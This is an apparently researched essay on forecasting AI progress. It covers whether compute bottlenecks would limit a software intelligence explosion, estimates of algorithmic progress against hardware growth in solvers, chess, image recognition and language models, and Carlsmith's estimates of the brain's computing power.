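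Josephson and his colleagues sorted improvements to language models by whether they help at small scale or only with a lot of compute. They tested several on a reduced version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. Improvements that need large compute can give gains of 10 to 50 times or more, and Josephson thinks they may account for around 99% of the total gain so far. He concludes that the speed of any software explosion would depend on how easily AI systems could discover more improvements of this kind.

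His example of progress under constraint is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers had limited access to advanced chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. So developers can do a great deal with limited hardware. But Josephson points out that the most important methods DeepSeek used work best at scale, and 2.8 million chip-hours is still a very large run.

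The 99% is a loose estimate. A test at one model size cannot show how a gain changes with size, so Josephson's team relied on published work for much of the sorting, and nearly all the compute-dependent improvements they found were the Transformer and its derivatives. The Transformer already beat the LSTM nearly eightfold in Gundlach and colleagues' easiest test, at a scale of about 10^15 FLOP, which a modern AI chip can complete in seconds. A small laboratory could therefore have spotted the biggest improvement of the period, though not how big it would become. The Chinchilla rule is a better example of a finding that only larger experiments could reveal.

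### How fixed compute could cap the pace

Economists have a standard formula for output that depends on two inputs, when each can partly replace the other:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of research labour (human or AI), and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ determines how easily labour can replace compute, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits software progress however much of the other is available.

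Set K and L to 1 today, so that the pace is also 1. Give the inputs equal weight (α = 0.5) and let ρ = −0.2. Now hold compute fixed and let labour grow without limit. L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero, which leaves

Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 2^5 = 32

Tom Davidson works through this case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and rounds the ceiling to about 30. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software improve about 30 times as fast as it does today, but no faster. Other values of ρ give very different ceilings:

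| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Unlike Tadepalli's ceiling, which arose because people still had to do some of the tasks, the compute ceiling would remain even if AI did all the research. Because ideas get harder to find, progress slows over time if research effort is capped.

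Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up in software progress from unlimited AI labour to somewhere between about 2 and 100 times. An earlier Epoch AI post used a figure for American manufacturing that corresponds to −0.4, which would limit the speed-up to six times. But these estimates are for factories, and AI research may be quite different.

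### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They show that the answer decides whether the loop of AI improving AI can take off on fixed hardware:

- If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and the usual threshold applies: the returns to software research, r, must exceed 1.
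- If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but fixed compute still weakens the loop. With equal weights on labour and compute, r must exceed 2.
- If σ is below 1, the loop takes off only if a fixed team of human researchers could already have produced an explosion alone, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI. They add that these may be too high, because compute was growing quickly throughout the period the data cover.

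Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that time, and they estimated σ = 2.58 from how strongly the companies responded by using more compute per employee. At that value, a 10% rise in salaries relative to the price of compute goes with about 28% more compute per employee. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes, and a compute shortage would not stop an explosion.

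They then changed one assumption and supposed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. The relevant input is then research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. Frontier runs grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even though each FLOP became cheaper. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra frontier experiments.

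The data don't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they took one report that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the near-zero result may be due in large part to how they built the data. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The ratio is also doubtful for 2024, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Cunningham's team, which includes both Whitfill and Wu, now calls the findings inconclusive.

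### Davidson's replies

Davidson accepts that compute could eventually limit progress but doubts that it would do so early. In the Forethought note, several of his replies question the borrowed values of ρ. Economists usually estimate these values from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whichever input has become abundant, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise in days. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them cleverer. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

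He also thinks the ceilings are implausibly low. With unlimited brilliant labour, a company could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of its software. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement about a situation nobody has seen, and he invites sceptics to argue for a low ceiling.

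A more direct reply is that researchers need compute only to run experiments, and if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. Sceptics answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and that better algorithms don't add to those because the frontier moves too. Davidson responds that, by this argument, software progress should have slowed over the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress did not slow.

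That is a good argument against the strictest form of the bottleneck claim. Josephson grants the point but suspects that "small" experiments are now large by any earlier standard. A test on a few hundred modern chips is tiny compared with a frontier run, but it uses far more compute than researchers had a few years ago and may be big enough to show which ideas will scale. Also, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the software progress that did not slow came from larger training runs using methods researchers already had. In that case, steady measured progress is weak evidence about whether researchers were short of experiments.

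Davidson is closer to the sceptics than the debate suggests. He puts the chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware at 10–40%. Epoch AI's essay, which argues that compute bottlenecks will be strong, puts the chance of that much software progress in a year at about 15%. For ρ between −0.2 and 0, the range Davidson favours, 1,000 times today's labour would make progress 10 to 32 times as fast, and a million times the labour would make it 24 to 1,000 times as fast. The exact value of ρ within that range therefore matters much more late in an explosion than early on, and human-level software might need only the early part. But at −0.4, the manufacturing figure, 1,000 times the labour would make progress only five times as fast.

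### What slower compute growth would do to the forecast

Compute need not stop growing to affect the date. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what happens if it merely grows more slowly. They use METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 while OpenAI's research and training compute also grew at a steady rate. Their model has two parts. The horizon depends on effective compute, and software improves according to the law of motion for ideas, but with experimental compute as the only research input. After a short adjustment, this gives

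growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The number γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute. With γ estimated at about 0.45 and methods unchanged, a model trained with ten times the compute can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. The ratio λ/β measures how much software improves as experimental compute grows. Since γ, λ and β are constants, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

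The result follows from leaving research labour out of the model. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software explosion, and that their forecast holds only while compute is the real constraint. They checked another part of the model using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. This check tests how trained models respond to compute, but not whether more researchers would have found better methods.

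The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028. On the old trend, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach it in 2033. An 80% success rate on the same tasks would come seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows. The delays also grow if each increase in compute helps less than the last, in which case even the week-long milestone slips by seven years instead of two.

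Adding human researchers to the model barely changes the result. Halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. Adding AIs that do research would change it much more, since their numbers could grow as fast as the software that runs them improves. So the forecast is best read as the outcome if AI does little to speed up its own improvement. Even then, AI reaches the 50% milestone well before the early 2040s, although completing month-long software tasks half the time is some way short of matching human cognition.

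A slowdown in compute growth might limit software progress less if it came later. Forethought's notes suggest thinking of larger compute as making new improvements possible. If developers reached 10^32 FLOP before growth stopped, they might still have many methods to discover that would have been useless at 10^27, though nobody knows how many. The same scale-dependence that makes past software progress look weaker could then make a later software explosion more likely.

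### Experiments that could settle the question

The most direct test is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and measure how much each team achieves. If extra researchers help only the teams that also get extra compute, then compute is a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues list this experiment among the evidence they most want, but note that it would be expensive. AI agents could supply the labour more cheaply. It would be cheaper still for a company to ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

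Epoch AI's essay calls for training experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues, but at much larger scales and covering better data and the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, so that outsiders can estimate r properly.

Some of this work has begun. Patel's small-scale experiment separated gains due to data from gains due to model design, but it did not vary the supply of researchers. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the randomised trial as future work.

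OpenAI surveyed its research staff on what they would give up to keep their AI agents. The median answers suggest that losing 40% of a team hurts as much as losing 30% of its compute. If so, compute carries about 59% of the weight in research and labour 41%. In Whitfill and Wu's middle case, where σ is exactly 1, r would then have to exceed about 2.4 for software to accelerate on fixed hardware. But the survey does not measure σ, because OpenAI did not ask what staff could do with far more labour and the same compute.

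## How fast software has improved compared with hardware

Cotra's date and the estimates of r both depend on how fast software has been improving. For language models, published rates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error bars, according to Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI. The rates for older kinds of software are more certain because the old programs still run, so researchers can time them on new computers and sometimes try new programs on old computers.

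### Solvers for planning problems

A linear program is a planning problem, such as finding the cheapest blend of fuels, in which the costs and limits are all simple sums. In a mixed-integer program, some of the answers must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send, which usually makes the problem much harder. Companies sell software, called solvers, for both kinds.

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared the best commercial solvers of about 2001 with those of 2020. To measure the hardware gain, they ran the same solver on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor, which was about 20 times faster. They then ran both generations of solvers on the modern machine. On problems that both could finish within a day, the new solvers were about 9 times faster at linear programs and 50 times faster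 at mixed-integer ones. Hardware and software together therefore gave speedups of about 180 times and 1,000 times.

The 50-fold speed-up leaves out the biggest improvement. A standard collection contains 240 mixed-integer problems, and the old solvers could not finish 149 of them in 24 hours, even on the modern machine. The new solvers typically took 104 seconds on those problems. Counting each failure as a 24-hour run would raise the overall speed-up to 335, and adding penalties for failure could raise it past 8,000. Koch and colleagues therefore reported the speed-up separately from the result for problems the old solvers could not finish. More computing would have done little for the old solvers. Extending their time limit from two hours to 24 let them solve only 14 more problems.

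However, some of the 50-fold software speedup is arguably due to hardware. The new solvers could split their work among eight processor cores, which the old ones mostly could not, while the 20-fold hardware figure is for a single core. Solver companies have also tuned their recent products on these test problems.

Records covering longer periods show much larger gains. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* describes a benchmark on which integer-programming software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a speedup of about 680,000-fold, while hardware improved about 1,500-fold under Moore's law. The chief executive of the solver company Gurobi designed that benchmark, and Hernandez and Brown warn that he had an incentive to show large gains. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on such solvers, reports a similar software speedup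 of 780,000-fold between 1991 and 2015, but a hardware speedup of 570,000-fold from 1993. The two hardware figures differ by a factor of almost 400, presumably because the first tracks single chips and the second much larger machines. On a logarithmic scale, software supplied 65% of the total gain by the first paper's figures and 51% by the second's.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) tested solvers, which are programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true. It compared modern solvers on 20-year-old computers with 20-year-old solvers on modern computers. Progress in software mattered at least as much as progress in hardware.

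### Chess programs

Elo ratings measure chess ability and predict how often one player will beat another. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked for trials that would separate the effect of better ideas from that of adapting to bigger machines. A forum writer, hippke, ran some of them in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021).

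Rebel 6, a strong 1990s chess program, was rated 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium processor. Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630 on a 2020 computer. When hippke ran both programs on the same modern hardware, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games against Stockfish and won none. That result put Rebel 941 points behind Stockfish, at a rating of 2,689. About 200 times more computing therefore accounted for 274 of the original 1,215-point gap, or 23%, and better software accounted for the other 77%.

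Hardware and software contributed more equally in a comparison over eight years. Between 2013 and 2021, good desktop processors became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish, enough to close half the gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 (189 of 379 points). According to hippke, the results differ because each doubling of computing adds fewer points than the last, so hardware's share shrinks over longer periods.

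Most of the discrepancy disappears if one measures progress in computing instead of rating points. Rebel has to examine about 800 times as many positions per move as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, and Stockfish 3 needs about 32 times as much computing. Hardware improved 200-fold over the long period and 8-fold over the short one, so software supplied 56% of the progress over the long period and 63% over the short one.

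The reverse experiment is to run a modern program on an old machine. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Stockfish 8 played 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs. On a modern computer it had a rating of about 3,400. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, it would still have reached about 3,000 on an ordinary computer of 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and would have matched Kasparov on a chip on sale in 1994. Much of the improvement in chess software would therefore have worked on the old machines. These results don't show whether anyone could have developed that software with only the old machines to test it on.

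### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute it takes to train a program to match AlexNet's 2012 performance, which means including the right label among its first five guesses for 79.1% of pictures in a standard collection. By 2019, the best method needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, while Moore's law would have made the same compute about 11 times cheaper. The newer program made 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures, and each pass took half as much calculation.

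Even this fairly clean measurement depends on the details of training. AlexNet nearly reached its final accuracy in 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* also reports that a smoother schedule for adjusting the networks during training often made the newer ones look 2 to 4 times more efficient, with little effect on their final performance.

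| Task | Period | Software gain | Hardware gain | Software's share, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 | 42% |
| Mixed-integer programs | 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 | 57% |
| Chess, Rebel 6 to Stockfish 13 | 1994–2020 | 800 | 200 | 56% |
| Chess, Stockfish 3 to 13 | 2013–2021 | 32 | 8 | 63% |
| Image recognition | 2012–2019 | 44 | 11 | 61% |

In each of these fields, software and chips contributed gains of the same order. A 2013 survey by Katja Grace, which Hernandez and Brown summarise, was a little less favourable to software. It put the gains from algorithms at 50% to 100% of those from hardware in several fields. Grace considered even that optimistic, because people tend to study problems where progress is fast and easy to measure.

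The table compares software only with better chips, but AI developers also bought far more chips. With those purchases included, software accounts for only about 20% of the combined growth from 2012 to 2018, based on Hernandez and Brown's figures.

### Two ways to measure language models

Researchers work out how fast software has improved from data on language models that companies have already released, because retraining every important model with older and newer methods would be too expensive. They do this in one of two ways.

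Ho calls the simpler method "lines on a graph". The researcher picks a score and lists each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. Plotting that compute against the release dates gives a falling line, whose slope is the yearly rate. Aaron Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year across score levels, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

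Such lines are often fitted to only a few models. At one of Scher's score levels, the slope was 30,000-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, the rate would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year.

The other method is to fit an equation that links ability, compute and time. Ho and colleagues did this for prediction error, using more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. Their halving time of eight months has a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* first combines 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, then uses

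ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes with the same methods and data, so the differences in ability came from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

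That result is very sensitive to k. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a 4-fold improvement a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20-fold. If extra compute adds little to ability, software accounts for more of the observed progress in the equation.

| Estimate | Method | Software gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Mainly an equation | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
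| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Equation | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mainly an equation | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Lines on a graph | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | Judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Ho gives the first two ranges as 95% intervals, while the last two are 80% intervals based on a person's judgement. The range of 1 to 50 comes from the separate results for the Llama generations.

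### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text after their initial training. Scher used the benchmark scores of finished models, which also benefit from post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained roughly 10-fold in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. An analysis of prediction error misses such gains. But companies also prepare their models for well-known benchmarks, which can raise scores without improving the models as much at real work.

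Scher's figure is also a catch-up rate. It measures how fast the resources needed to reach a level of ability fall after someone has first reached it. Catching up can be much faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can learn from a leading model's outputs and know that the goal is achievable. Epoch AI reports in *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. The frontier rate matters more for forecasting when software will match human cognition, because nobody has yet trained a system at that level for others to copy.

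Estimates from the same data vary with the method used. Ho's essay gives three from the team that built the combined scale of ability: 6-fold a year from their main equation, 10-fold from direct comparisons between models and 20-fold from a different way of fitting the equation.

Ho's best guess of a 10-fold gain a year is meant to cover all training, including post-training. Ho checks this figure by comparing DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would have to be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look that different. Ho suspects that better data and scale-dependent improvements explain much of the measured gain, but admits that they may not fully resolve the discrepancy.

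### Whitfill's objection

A more technical objection concerns the equations. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, sets out a simplified version of the one that Ho and colleagues used:

ln(error) = constant − β × ln(training data) − g × years

β measures how much extra data helps, and g measures how much the error falls each year when the amount of data stays the same. Dividing g by β gives the rate of software progress, meaning how fast data would have to grow to match the effect of better methods.

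The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. If developers with better methods make do with less data, their models do well on small amounts of data, which makes data look less useful than it is. The estimate of β is then too low, and g/β too high. If the companies with the best methods also collect the most data, β is too high and g/β too low. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the equation gave 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

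Whitfill has a reason to suspect that Ho and colleagues overestimate software progress. Experiments that change the amount of data and keep the method fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. On that comparison, their equation overstates the logarithm of the yearly gain by a factor of about nine. Correcting for this reduces a 3-fold yearly gain to only 13% a year, which is slower than chips improve.

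Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, and the two values of β could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data, but Ho has since conceded that the objection is potentially devastating. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of the problem by estimating k from models that share a recipe, and it still finds a 6-fold improvement a year. That makes a rate as low as 13% seem unlikely, but the check depends on just twelve Llama models.

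### GPT-2 for $73

GPT-2 and nanochat can be compared directly, without an equation. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours, at about $8 per chip-hour, for a total of $43,000. Nanochat, by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

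Byrnes's guess at the split, from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, translates into these yearly rates:

| Source | Factor over seven years | Factor per year | Share, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.29 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 1.26 | 25% |
| Optimisation for the hardware | 2.5 | 1.14 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 1.35 | 33% |

Only the first factor comes from a measured trend, a 30% yearly rise in the FLOP that a dollar buys. However, the total for software is less sensitive to errors than the individual entries are. With a hardware factor of 6, software improved 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. A hardware factor of 12 would lower that yearly rate to 1.75-fold, and a factor of 3 would raise it to 2.1-fold.

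All of these rates are faster than hardware's, but well below 10-fold a year. The GPT-2 comparison might understate progress at the frontier, because GPT-2 was small and already used the Transformer, and because matching it doesn't count anything newer models can do that GPT-2 could not. It might also overstate progress, because nanochat was trained on educational text selected far more carefully than GPT-2's web pages, and that kind of knowledge raises scores on the test.

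Dario Amodei has guessed that better methods and more efficient use of hardware now cut the compute needed about 4-fold a year. Sustained for seven years, that would be a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes does not find credible. Amodei was describing only the current rate, however, and his team had earlier estimated 1.68-fold a year. Byrnes suspects double counting. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buy more chips and drop to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. If the company records that as a 1.5-fold software gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it has counted the same improvement twice.

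### Why falling prices overstate software progress

The most dramatic recent figures are for prices. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

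The average combines benchmarks on which costs fell steadily with others on which they stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* reports that the decline slowed from 66% a quarter at the start (about 75-fold a year) to 32% two years later (about 5-fold a year). Roodman and Bye describe the trend as five years long, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the study tracked costs only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier part.

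Cheaper chips explain some of the fall in price. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, a 13-fold annual fall leaves a factor of about 9 for everything else. Some of that factor reflects pricing decisions, since a company can cut its profit margin or sell at a loss without improving its software.

Distillation also lowers prices. A company can distil an expensive large model into a small one and sell the small model's answers cheaply, even if training the next frontier model takes as much compute as before. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason running costs have fallen.

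*The Price of Progress* tries to isolate the contribution of software by looking only at open models, which many companies can host in competition with each other, and dividing out the falling price of hardware. The remaining improvement is about 3-fold a year, compared with 5- to 10-fold for prices as a whole. The study also cites work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another, so the 3-fold estimate probably depends on the choice of test too.

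Earlier price studies measured the cost per token, and their results varied even more. Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching a given score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so a lower price per token doesn't necessarily make the answer cheaper. Roodman avoids that problem by measuring the cost per question.

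Training costs have also fallen faster than the compute required. In a public contest described by Hernandez and Brown, the cost of training an image classifier to a set standard fell 184-fold within a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. The compute needed for that standard had fallen only about 10-fold. The rest of the saving came from better chips, cheaper cloud services and entrants who left their chips idle less often.

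### How fast hardware is growing

Chip performance per dollar is the slowest-growing hardware measure. Epoch AI puts its growth at 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, while Byrnes's figure of 30% a year covers a longer period.

Total computing capacity grows faster because companies keep buying more chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year before November 2026. Google's manufacturing partner Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. The number of chips rose about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful designs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold.

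FLOP/s also misses some hardware progress. Epoch AI's index of capacity for running AI agents, which includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, grew 4.6-fold in a year when arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Some of the fall in the price of AI that appears to come from better software may therefore come from better memory and faster connections.

Training compute at the frontier has grown fastest over the long run. From AlexNet in 2012 to Grok 4 in 2025, it increased about 5-fold a year. The recent rates for faster chips, more chips and longer runs multiply to about 3.6-fold. But the growth is uneven, and a better model does not always take more compute. As Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-5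 was nevertheless ahead by 0.56 points, about as much as the frontier usually gains in a year. (GPT-5 also reasons at length before answering, so some of its lead came from compute spent on running it.)

### Has software outrun chips?

AI software has improved faster than hardware. Chip performance per dollar grows 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, while software efficiency grew 1.9-fold a year in the GPT-2 case and 1.7-fold in image recognition, and the central estimates for language models start at 3-fold. Applying Whitfill's correction at full strength would reverse this result, as would counting only the improvements that help equally at every scale, but neither seems the best interpretation of the evidence as a whole.

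It is less clear outside AI that software has improved faster than hardware. Software for mixed-integer programs and chess has improved faster than the chips it runs on, but not by much, and software for linear programs has improved more slowly. Ho and colleagues found that language modelling had progressed faster than other fields of software.

### Has software contributed more than compute?

Software's share of progress is harder to determine, because software progress must be compared with the growth of compute from all sources, including spending. The table gives the share for several rates of software progress. The first column of percentages assumes that frontier training compute grows 4-fold a year, and the second assumes that it grows only as fast as total capacity did in 2026.

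| Software gain per year | Basis | Share if compute grows 4-fold | Share if compute grows 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13-fold | 3-fold rate with Whitfill's correction | 8% | 11% |
| 1.9-fold | GPT-2 to nanochat | 32% | 41% |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 44% | 53% |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 56% | 65% |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 62% | 71% |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allows a direct estimate of software's share of AI progress. Frontier models gained 0.55 points of ability a year, and better software would have added about 0.3 points a year even if training compute had stayed the same. Software's share is therefore about 54%, but it could be anywhere from 18% to 91%, because the estimate of software's contribution ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 points. Ho and colleagues concluded that compute had mattered more than software up to 2023, and Epoch AI's *AI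 in 2030* still describes scaling compute as the key to AI progress.

An even split between software and hardware is about as much as these numbers support. Software's share may be smaller, mainly because part of its measured gain appears only when training runs grow. But most of the estimates capture post-training poorly, and companies now rely on it more, which is the main reason the share may be larger.

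Software's share of the growth in effective compute could also rise even if software improved no faster. If total computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, frontier training runs can keep growing 4-fold a year only if developers devote an ever larger part of their chips to a single run. If growth in training runs slowed to 2.6-fold a year, a steady 3-fold annual gain in software efficiency would account for 53% of the growth in effective compute, up from 44%, while effective compute would grow about 8-fold a year instead of 12-fold.

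## How much computing and data human thinking takes

To forecast when software will match human cognition, researchers need to know how far it has to go as well as how fast it is improving. They use the brain as a benchmark and estimate how much computation a computer would need to do the same work. Moravec scaled up from the retina and estimated 10^14 operations per second. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform any cognitive task as well as the brain does, given the right software. He finds estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

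### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith gives most weight to a count of the signals that pass between neurons. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gets the range in three steps:

- The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
- A neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second.
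- Working out what one signal does to the receiving neuron takes 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Bostrom's high figure of 10^17 came largely from assuming 100 signals a second at each synapse. At one signal a second, his calculation gives 2.5 × 10^15.

It is harder to say how much of a cell's chemistry a program can leave out. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell matters to thinking only if it changes the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets the signals right can ignore the rest. He expects the same estimate of computing power to cover learning, and he expects other forms of signalling, such as chemicals that drift between cells, to add little because they are slower or less precise. But one very detailed neural network model of a single neuron could imply 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

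His other methods give these figures:

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Retina, using Moravec's figure | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, using newer neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex, compared with an image classifier | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Communication between neurons, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limit | At most about 7 × 10^21 |

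The two retina estimates differ so much because Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion. The retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light, and networks that predict its output need 10,000 to 100,000 times more computing than he estimated. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds further uncertainty, because the brain is anywhere from a thousand to a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use.

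Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from a program that classifies a picture with 10^9 FLOP, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. In his middle case, he assumed that recognising pictures as well as a person does would take 100 times more computing, and that this task uses 1% of the visual cortex, which holds 1–10% of the brain's neurons. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls the 100 and the 1% "very made-up".

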